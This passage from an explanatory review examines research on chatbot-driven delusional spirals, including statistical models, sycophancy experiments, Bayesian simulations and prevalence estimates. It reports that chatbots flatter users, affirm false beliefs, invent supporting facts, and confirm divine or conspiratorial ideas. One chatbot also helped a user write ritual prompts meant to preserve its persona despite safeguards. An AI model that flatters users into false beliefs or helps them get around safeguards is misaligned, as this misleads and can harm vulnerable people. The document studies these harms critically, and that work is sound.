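A larger λ means that influence fades faster. If λ were 0.2, for example, an endorsement would lose half its influence after about three and a half messages by the party it affects. Mehta and colleagues estimated λ separately for each path, so they did not have to assume that stronger influences last longer.

They then removed the path from chatbot to user, which left a model in which users' delusional statements depend only on the users themselves. It fitted the logs substantially worse. The full model gave these results:

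| Earlier endorsement by | Later endorsement by | Average addition to log-odds | Messages with odds raised by at least 65% | Number of messages over which influence persisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 1.09 | 47.1% | 17 |
| User | User | 0.39 | 28.3% | 10 |
| Chatbot | User | 0.38 | 30.3% | 9 |
| User | Chatbot | 0.24 | 12.5% | 4 |

Adding 1.09 to the log-odds roughly triples the odds, and adding 0.24 raises them by about a quarter. The margins of error for the three smaller averages overlap, so their order could be due to chance. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies was clearly the largest and lasted longest. Users' effect on the chatbot was strong at first but mostly gone after four replies.

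It is unsurprising that the chatbot's earlier replies strongly affect its later ones, since they are part of the context for each new reply. Mehta and colleagues conclude that public discussion has put too much weight on sycophancy. A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still prolong a delusion by staying consistent with something it had written twenty messages earlier. They therefore want tests of whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since built a test of current models from transcripts provided by people who reported harm.

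However, some of what looks like the chatbot's influence on itself may come from the user. If a man asks for a chapter on his theory of time and then types "go on" ten times, the judge would probably mark each chapter as endorsing a delusion but leave his requests unmarked. The model would then attribute each chapter to the one before it, although he had asked for them all. Mehta and colleagues also treat every label as correct, so errors in the labels add to the problem.

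They acknowledge that the order of events is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be, and that inducing delusions to run one would be unethical. Researchers could test the chatbot's side without harming anyone by taking a saved transcript, replacing the chatbot's earlier endorsements with neutral replies, and having the same model regenerate the next message. If it still endorsed the delusion as often, the influence of its earlier replies would be smaller than the estimate of 1.09 suggests. The effect on the user is harder to isolate. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, study it with a formal model of belief instead of real chats.

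The analysis also covers only endorsements, not replies in which the chatbot disagreed, so Mehta and colleagues cannot say whether a correction weakens a user's belief, has no effect or makes the user defend it harder.

### Long conversations and long series of conversations

The typical conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs was short, although accounts of spirals lasting three weeks or six months suggest one enormous chat. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven from each side. A few huge conversations raised the average to 82, and the longest had 5,067 messages.

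The median can also understate the role of long conversations. The shorter half of the conversations can contain at most about 9% of all messages, so most of what users read and wrote came in longer ones. Individual users' histories give better evidence that exposure accumulated across sessions. Fourteen users submitted more than one conversation, and the longest made up between 1% and 19% of each user's messages. The heaviest user exchanged 121,415 messages in 984 conversations over 583 days, and the longest conversation had 1,418 messages. Stanford HAI's article on the study obscures the difference between a single conversation and a user's full history when it describes the data as "19 real conversations".

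Starting a new chat can clear the chatbot's earlier agreement from the context, but a user who was already convinced of a theory will probably still believe it the next day, and may describe it in the new chat as established fact.

Cross-session memory can restore some of the old text, and users in the study also restored it themselves. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, pasted the message into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then described the result as "emergent behavior". Another user made up a ritual greeting to test whether they had reached the same being in each new chat. Six of the 19 logs contained rituals. Users often feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot.

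Mehta and colleagues' model cannot capture any of this, because they reset every influence to zero at the start of each conversation. Their figure of 17 messages describes persistence only within a single chat. They also estimate a starting level for each person, which allows for a general tendency to make delusional statements, but this level is fixed, so it cannot show a belief growing stronger over several weeks. The chatbot's long-term effect on users could therefore be larger than their results suggest.

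The logs give little direct evidence about the memory feature. ChatGPT's exports include system and context messages that users do not see but that can affect the replies. Moore and colleagues left these messages out of their analysis. To measure what carries over between conversations, researchers would need to know what the product had stored about a user when each conversation began. They could then compare new chats that started with and without those notes.

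Interviews can cover the time between chats. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who say they went through a spiral. Moore and colleagues report that many of the people interviewed had also contributed logs, and that their accounts matched the logs.

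## Why would a chatbot reinforce a false belief?

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. Because people rate agreement highly, training on their ratings makes a model prone to affirm a user's false idea. The user takes this as evidence, becomes more confident and says more. All of this stays in the context, which makes the next reply more likely to affirm the idea. Mehta and colleagues found signs of this mutual influence in the chat logs, but logs alone can't explain it. Experiments support most of the steps individually, but none followed the whole loop in people, so the claim that the steps combine into a spiral still rests on simulations, formal models and case histories.

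### Why people reward agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments in which 2,405 Americans read or received AI replies about a conflict with another person. Some replies took the participant's side and others said the participant was in the wrong. Participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable model more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it with similar questions was about 13% higher.

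This is good evidence that people prefer agreement, but only indirect evidence about training. Participants judged replies about their own conduct, real or imagined. Hired raters who compare two replies to a stranger's message have less reason to prefer flattery, so the ratings a developer collects from them could be less biased. But users who press a thumbs-up button in their own chats are in much the same position as the participants.

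Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call the underlying problem proxy failure. A developer wants replies that are accurate and good for the user in the long run, but can't measure either directly, so the training uses ratings instead. A reply that feels good now can then score higher than one the user would later be grateful for. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to judging a scholar's contribution by counting citations. They add that raters have biases, including a preference for information that supports what they already think, and that training passes these biases on to the model.

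Cheng and colleagues did not test that last step, because they did not train a model on their participants' ratings. They did find that, across 11 existing models, including GPT-4o, the models endorsed a user's actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The human figure for those posts is 0% because the researchers selected them by that vote, so the comparison overstates the gap between models and people, although 51% is still a high rate.

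The models also endorsed 47% of the statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful acts on which they took a clear side. The typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it openly endorsed perhaps one in ten of the full set.

### Warmer models make more errors

Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this changes the content of chatbots' answers, using five models, including GPT-4o. They took real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained each model on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

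The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by more when the user brought feelings or a mistaken belief into the question:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
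| The question and a wrong answer the user believes | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user writes that he feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model kindly replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 10 to 30 extra points, presumably for the worst combinations of model and question, since the averages are lower.

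To test whether any retraining would do this damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' errors ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the damage.

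Instructing a model to be warm can have a similar effect to training it to be warm. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave this instruction to two of the models. Errors rose less consistently than with training, but by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in the other when the user stated a wrong belief. Users can give such instructions themselves, so someone who asks a chatbot to be a loving companion may also make it less likely to correct him.

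It is less certain why warmer models would be less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models pick up the link from human writing, in which people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. Their results fit that idea, but they didn't test it. Their experiment also used single messages and questions with known answers, so it explains why a chatbot might affirm a false belief once, but not why it would become more agreeable as the conversation goes on.

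### Long contexts change a model's answers

The experiment closest to this question is from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, had it carry out a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the same question again. They use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives, and make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

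In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a question of safety from opposite sides for ten rounds. In another, one model tried to persuade the other, for example by supplying facts. These are the shares of answers that changed:

| Model | After debate | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% |

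Models also changed their answers without anyone arguing with them. After reading up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 researched the subject on the web and worked from short excerpts, it changed only 1.7%, which suggests that asking it the same political question twice makes little difference by itself.

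The models' answers changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, but their actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. So a chatbot that runs programs for a user, as ChatGPT did for Brooks, might keep changing what it does after its stated opinion has settled.

Geng and colleagues also blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, but this had no consistent effect on how often the answer changed. They conclude that the general drift of a text matters more than any particular fact in it. This is weak evidence because the check covered only ten political topics. If the result also holds for chats, deleting the message in which a chatbot first called a theory revolutionary would not be enough to undo the effect.

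None of this reproduces a delusional spiral. The other party in the experiment argued against the model's first answer, whereas a user in a spiral mostly builds on what the chatbot has already accepted. The debates better match the early stage, when a chatbot still expresses doubts and an earnest user persuades it. Geng and colleagues asked their second question straight after the task, so their tests don't show how long a change lasts, and nobody in them was deluded or in distress. The tests do show that text in the context can overturn a model's answer in a few rounds. The more specific claim that a chatbot's own affirmations lead to further affirmations depends on Mehta and colleagues' statistical estimate.

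### What affirmation does to the user

Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence of how agreeable replies affect users. In two of their experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people had judged them to be at fault, then read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got agreeable replies felt more in the right than other participants, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or try to put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had been told they were wrong apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been told they were right.

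Participants trusted advice less when the researchers said it came from an AI rather than a person, but it changed their judgement just as much. Whether the advice sounded friendly or neutral also made no difference. This doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who measured how training a model to be warm changes its answers. A warm tone may add little persuasion by itself, but training a model to sound warm makes it agree with more falsehoods, and that agreement may be what persuades people.

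Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The effect was stronger in people who saw the source as objective. This helps to explain why a chatbot's praise could influence someone more than praise from a friend, who has an obvious reason to be nice.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the experiments compared replies that took the participant's side with replies that disapproved, and had no neutral condition. Some of the gap could therefore come from disapproval making people humbler, rather than from affirmation strengthening what they already thought. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants tended to read one as mild approval. That is a fair reason, and the finding suggests that a chatbot may encourage users just by not objecting.

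Feeling more justified in a quarrel is also very different from believing that one has broken the world's encryption. In most quarrels, both sides have a point. A single chat also can't show whether the effect builds up, and measuring that would take trials lasting weeks. The experiments show that affirmation can change an ordinary person's judgement, which the loop requires, but not that it can produce a delusion.

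### An illustration: how empty agreement can look like evidence

A user can reason correctly from a chatbot's replies and still end up badly wrong if she misjudges how often it agrees. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a user gives her theory a 1% chance of being true. She thinks the chatbot endorses true claims 80% of the time and false claims 40% of the time. In fact, it endorses 80% of all claims, whether true or false. Of its 20 replies about her theory, 16 endorse it.

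By her reckoning, an endorsement is twice as likely if the theory is true (0.8 against 0.4), so each one should double the odds. A reply without an endorsement is a third as likely if the theory is true (0.2 against 0.6), so it should cut the odds to a third. She started with odds of 1 to 99, which gives:

odds = (1/99) × 2¹⁶ × (1/3)⁴ = (1/99) × 65,536 / 81 ≈ 8.2

Odds of 8.2 to 1 are a probability of about 89%, and twenty more replies in the same proportion would take her above 99.9%. But the replies carried no information about the theory, because the chatbot would have endorsed it in 16 of 20 replies whether it was true or false. If she had known this, she would still put the probability at 1%.

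She expected the chatbot to flatter her by endorsing four in ten false claims, but that allowance was too small. Under her assumptions, her confidence in the theory grows whenever the chatbot endorses it in more than about 61% of replies, and it did so in 16 of 20. The four replies that didn't endorse it may also have made the other 16 seem more considered, although the chatbot was no better at telling true claims from false ones.

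### The model of Chandra and colleagues

In this illustration the chatbot's replies don't depend on what the user believes, so there is no feedback loop. Chandra and colleagues add one. Their model has these parts:

- H is the claim in question, which is either 0 or 1. In their example, 0 means that vaccines are dangerous and 1 means that they are safe. The truth is always 1.
- The user's belief is the probability she gives to each value of H. She starts at 50% for each.
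- D₁ and D₂ are two facts that the chatbot could mention in a given round, like the day's headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favouring the falsehood.
- π is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. At 0 the chatbot is always impartial, and at 1 it is always sycophantic.

Each round begins with the user stating an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times in ten. The chatbot looks at the two facts and reports one. An impartial reply reports one of them at random and truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

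new belief in H ∝ p′(reply | facts) × p(facts | H) × old belief in H

Here p′ is the user's idea of how the chatbot chooses its replies, which may be wrong. Since she sees only the reply, she adds up the result over all the facts that could have led to it, then scales her beliefs in the two values of H to sum to 100%.

Chandra and colleagues first consider a "naive" user, who assumes that every reply is impartial. Each reply that favours the falsehood multiplies her odds that it is true by 1.5, because a fact favouring the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely to come up if the falsehood is true. Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic and she happens to voice the false opinion first. The chatbot supports it, and her confidence in the falsehood rises from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to voice it again, and if she does, her confidence rises to 69%. It passes 99% once the replies for the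 falsehood outnumber those against it by twelve.

The chatbot in this model is not trying to convince her of anything, and would have supported the truth as readily if she had voiced it first. In half of the simulations with constant sycophancy, she ends up certain of the truth.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They then tried two remedies: a chatbot that states only true facts, and an "informed" user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but has to work out how often.

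| Sycophantic chatbot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Naive | More than with an impartial chatbot at every π from 0.1 up, reaching half of all conversations at π = 1 |
| States only true facts | Naive | Fewer than with an inventing chatbot, but still more than with an impartial one from π = 0.1 up |
| May invent facts | Informed | Far fewer than for a naive user, but more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from 0.6 |
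| States only true facts | Informed | Fewer than for a naive user, but more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 up |

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random. It misled the naive user too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above 0. Random errors don't follow the user's opinion, so they tend to cancel out instead of reinforcing it.

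### Why truthful replies and warnings are not enough

A chatbot can reinforce a false belief while stating only true facts, by choosing which ones to mention. In the paper's set-up, a randomly chosen fact favours the falsehood 40% of the time. But if the chatbot has two facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one favours the falsehood, and a sycophantic chatbot will pick such a fact if the user has voiced the false opinion. Once a naive user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot will make her more sure of it on average. Below that level, its replies tend to make her less sure. A few unlucky replies at the start can therefore determine whether she ends up believing the falsehood.

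A chatbot could plausibly reinforce a false belief using only true statements. For example, if a user believes that the government is watching him, the chatbot could give him a long, accurate list of past surveillance programmes.

The informed user is harder to fool because she watches for a pattern. If the replies nearly always match what she has just said, she concludes that the chatbot is flattering her, ignores it and stays near 50%, so spirals become rarer at high values of π. With moderate sycophancy, some replies do carry information, so she is right to pay attention to them, but an unlucky run of replies can still mislead her. Selectively chosen truths fool her more often than made-up claims, probably because the pattern is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the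 judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

Real users do worse than the informed user. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. The researchers also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others didn't mind it.

The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title could mislead a reader about the first two rows of the table. The naive user calculates correctly, but like the user in the illustration, she has a false idea of how the chatbot works and never revises it. The informed user does revise hers, so the title's claim depends on the last two rows, where the effects are much smaller. The researchers acknowledge that the remedies can bring spirals down to slightly above the impartial level. They quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million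 people" to argue that small rates matter with so many users.

The starting belief of 50% also makes the user easier to convince. It is reasonable for a parent who is undecided about vaccines, but few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance they have overturned physics. To reach 99%, a naive user who starts at 1% would need 23 more replies for the falsehood than against it, compared with 12 for a user who starts at 50%. Chandra and colleagues say that a more sceptical start lowers all the rates but does not change the pattern between conditions.

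A bigger limitation is that the user in the model never becomes deluded in the clinical sense, because she would give up her false belief given enough contrary evidence. The model can explain how a person becomes 99% confident in a false belief, but not why Brooks trusted ChatGPT over his brother, or why Alary turned down medication because a chatbot shared his doubts.

Chandra and colleagues also suggest that their ideal user sets an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That doesn't quite follow, because a stubborn person who ignores chatbots will resist better than any Bayesian, though he'll also learn nothing from them. The model gives a good reason not to blame users for poor reasoning, but it doesn't show how likely a spiral is in real life.

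### Isolation and reality testing

The user in the model hears only from the chatbot, but most people have other sources, and these can matter a lot. Suppose the user who reached 89% also asks her friends, and she expects a friend to accept a true theory 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. If one friend doubts the theory, her confidence should drop to about 64%. If three friends independently doubt it, her confidence should drop to 8%, even after 16 endorsements from the chatbot.

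Psychiatrists call this kind of checking reality testing. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a spiral weakens it in two ways. The chatbot gives the user's beliefs what looks like outside confirmation from someone knowledgeable and kind. It also makes other people less necessary, since a chatbot won't reject anyone and has no needs to accommodate. A socially anxious person may come to prefer it, see friends less and so hear fewer doubts. Loneliness can in turn lead to longer chats and to treating the chatbot as a person. Unlike with a brother, the user can change the chatbot's instructions or start again if he doesn't like an answer.

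They expect people with some psychiatric conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. In the illustration, such a person might treat each endorsement as multiplying the odds by four instead of two, so about half as many would convince them. This is a reasonable inference from research on psychosis, but that research did not involve chatbots.

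Dohnány and colleagues tested part of their proposal in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoid to inquisitive. Over ten turns, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The result supports the claim that this model adapts to a paranoid user. It is weak evidence about people, as the researchers accept, because the "user" was also a language model. Reinforcement by some of the chatbots was also expected, because the researchers had instructed them to reinforce paranoia.

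Two of the researchers report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. These clinical impressions are a good reason to look further, but they can't separate the chatbot's influence from the course of the illness. There is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as a person makes users easier to sway. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which users answering general knowledge questions changed their minds more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent. How conscious they thought it was predicted this less well. In the preprint of the same article, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) call many parts of their proposal speculative and say they don't know how common the loop is. They also disclose that three of them work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, which matters because they argue that the chatbot's failings alone can't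 explain the harm.

Dohnány and colleagues' title compares the process to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. Nielsen and Osler object that in the classic cases a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to a healthy companion, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. They add that the condition is no longer a separate diagnosis in the DSM-5 or the latest ICD. The first objection is right about the history but does little to weaken the proposal, because Dohnány and colleagues describe two parties reinforcing each other and say explicitly that a chatbot's "delusion" is shorthand for the role it plays. In many of the reported cases, the first strange idea also came from the user.

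It is unclear whether only vulnerable users are at risk. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation affected people's judgement largely regardless of age, sex or personality, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. They did not test people with psychosis, and participants' sense of being in the right shifted by an average of between one and two points on a seven-point scale. Perhaps nearly everyone shifts a little, and only a few people, because of illness, isolation or lack of sleep, go on to lose touch with reality.

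## How many people are affected?

Nobody knows how many people have gone through a delusional spiral with a chatbot. The available figures come from two AI companies, a Danish health region, a support group and a few clinicians, and they measure different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of Danish psychiatric patients. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reports how many cases the Human Line, a support group, has documented.

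| Source | What the figure counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 1.5 million Claude conversations, December 12–19, 2025 | 0.076% |
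| Olsen and colleagues | Patients whose notes suggest possibly harmful chatbot use | 53,974 psychiatric patients, September 2022 to June 2025 | 38 patients (0.07%) |
| The Logic | Cases documented by the Human Line | Unknown | More than 240 |

Three of these results are close to 0.07% by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of users in one week, Sharma and colleagues' is a share of conversations, and Olsen and colleagues' is a share of patients over almost three years.

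### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. On that count, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, another 1.2 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap, so together they could include from 1.2 million to about 3 million people. Windows Central describes the 560,000 as people who turn to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI looked for signs in what users wrote, regardless of why they were using ChatGPT.

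The number of people who show signs over a year depends on how long the signs last. It could range from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if each week brought entirely new people. If the signs lasted three weeks, about as long as Allan Brooks's spiral, the group would turn over about 17 times a year, and 9.7 million people, or 1.2% of users, would show signs at some point.

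That would be twelve times the National Institute of Mental Health's highest estimate for new cases of psychosis, which is 100 per 100,000 people a year. OpenAI's category also includes mania, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference. More likely, many of the 560,000 have a long-standing illness and show signs week after week, or are not psychotic or manic at all.

OpenAI warns about false positives. Because the signs are so rare, a system that catches a useful share of real cases will also flag some users who are well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 160,000 of the 800 million users are psychotic or manic, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others. It would flag 144,000 users who are ill and about 400,000 who are not. The total of 544,000 is close to OpenAI's estimate, but nearly three-quarters of it would be false alarms.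 OpenAI's post doesn't give the real rate for either kind of error.

The estimate could also be too low. A user with delusions who asks ChatGPT only for recipes in a given week shows no sign of illness. OpenAI's definitions also treat isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania. Brooks's spiral is the best documented, but his therapist did not think he was psychotic, so the 0.07% might not include users like him.

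The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT contributed to a user's illness, even when OpenAI is right that the user is ill. People with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder also use chatbots, and some of them may be looking for help. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for mental health, depending on the sample. The 560,000 would include a man who tells ChatGPT that he is hearing voices again and then phones his doctor at its suggestion.

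OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of all messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the users who show these signs send about as many messages as everyone else, only one in seven of their messages contains them. If they send more, the proportion is smaller. Someone who checked a few of their messages at random would mostly find ordinary requests.

OpenAI published these estimates when it described changes to its model. It cautioned that the estimates might change significantly as its definitions and methods improve, and that later measurements might not be comparable. A lower figure later could therefore result from a new definition rather than from fewer people being affected.

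### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Sharma and McCain of Anthropic and two co-authors from outside the company studied what they call disempowerment. One form is "reality distortion potential", the potential for a conversation to lead the user to form false beliefs. They rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

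The researchers used two of Anthropic's models to rate the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those unlikely to be relevant, such as requests for help with code, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. When the researchers checked the first step, they found that it had kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. In the second step, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

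Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a severe rating counts as agreement even when the human chose moderate. Moderate cases were more than five times as common as severe ones, so if Opus rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe total. Sharma and colleagues say their figures give a broad picture, not precise estimates.

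The "severe" rating also applies to conversations without delusions, such as those in which Claude provides fabricated information. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of a user who suspects a rare disease because of generic symptoms. If Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, the conversation is rated severe. That is bad medical advice, but the user may drop the idea once a blood test comes back normal.

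Some of the severe conversations closely resemble the press cases. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against the user, often over 30 to 50 exchanges. In another, it confirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. To protect users' privacy, the researchers published summaries of such groups rather than individual chats, so outsiders can't tell what share of the 0.076% came from conversations like these.

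The researchers also checked conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on one, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. About one in ten of these conversations contained such signs, or about 720 of the full 1.5 million (0.048%). The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, since a user who later acts on a false belief may never mention it to Claude.

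These are counts of conversations, and the number of people could be much smaller. The heaviest user in Moore and colleagues' logs had 984 conversations in 583 days. Somebody like that had about 12 chances to enter Anthropic's sample in a single week. But the researchers rated each conversation separately, so they could miss a belief that grew a little in each of 40 short chats.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, assuming people use it as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any form of disempowerment. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use more for company and less for code could well have a higher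 overall rate, even if it were no more sycophantic than Claude.

To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 other conversations, on which users had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not establish why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the mix of people who press the buttons, and of conversations they rate, may also have changed. For instance, as models make fewer simple errors, users complain about them less, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback.

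Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these users, because people who believe a delusion see no reason to complain.

### Danish psychiatric records

Olsen and colleagues had the advantage of notes written by clinicians who had met the patients. They included everyone who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 1, 2022, and June 12, 2025, and searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. The words appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm.

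Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of the 38 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Mania, obsessions, depression, anxiety and other problems each affected fewer than five. Some of the harm did not involve reinforcing a false belief. For example, the 38 could include a patient with an eating disorder who used ChatGPT to count calories.

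In the same notes, 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness, talk through problems or feel less lonely, and 20 used them for practical tasks. The ratio of 38 to 32 doesn't give the odds of harm, because the notes contain only what a clinician thought worth writing down, and a patient who gets sensible advice about sleep from ChatGPT may never mention it.

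The records almost certainly miss most chatbot use. Only 126 of the patients (0.23%) had a note that mentioned a chatbot. If a quarter of all the patients had used one for their mental health, the low end of the survey estimates, that would be about 13,500 people, and the 126 would be less than 1% of them. The real gap may be smaller, because those surveys did not cover psychiatric patients and few Danes can have used ChatGPT in the first months of the study. But clinicians did not systematically ask about chatbots, and the search ended before most of the press coverage that might have prompted them to. The search would also have missed notes that referred to a chatbot only as Gemini or Claude.

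Aarhus University calls the cases "only the tip of the iceberg" and reports a clear increase in notes about possibly harmful use. Olsen and colleagues more cautiously describe an increase in notes that mention chatbots at all. Such notes would become more common as more patients used chatbots, even if the risk to each patient stayed the same. The researchers also say that their results do not give a rate of harm among patients. Their study does show that clinicians were recording cases of possibly harmful use before "AI psychosis" became a familiar phrase.

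### Cases that people report themselves

The Human Line's count has grown quickly. Early on, Futurism reported just over 50 submissions to the group's online form, and The Logic later reported more than 240 cases since the start of April 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the group has around 200 members, but some of them are friends and relatives, so that figure is not a count of cases.

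Part of this growth comes from the group's own search for cases. According to The Logic, staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm and send questionnaires to the people affected or to worried friends and relatives. More volunteers or another newspaper article would bring in more cases even if no more people were becoming ill. The questionnaires ask, for example, whether the person has lost a job, gone to hospital or come to believe that the AI is alive. They can't replace an examination, and a relative who fills one in may mistake an odd hobby for a delusion when a doctor would not.

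Self-referral also misses people. Those who still believe their delusions don't think they have anything to report, and if they live alone, they may have nobody to report for them. The total could therefore include some mistaken cases and still be a small fraction of the real number.

The Human Line collects cases in which somebody blames a chatbot, whereas OpenAI counted users with signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT played any part. The Logic is therefore wrong to call the Human Line's 240 cases a small sample of the hundreds of thousands of users in OpenAI's estimates.

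The Becker's Behavioral Health article *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center saw seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. It also reports that a forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and found that chatbot use had intensified the delusional thinking of two of them.

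The forensic psychiatrist does give a total, and two in 30 is about 7%. But with so few people, the true share among similar defendants could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The figure also applies only to people whom a court or lawyer had already sent to a psychiatrist.

### Would an increase show up in psychosis statistics?

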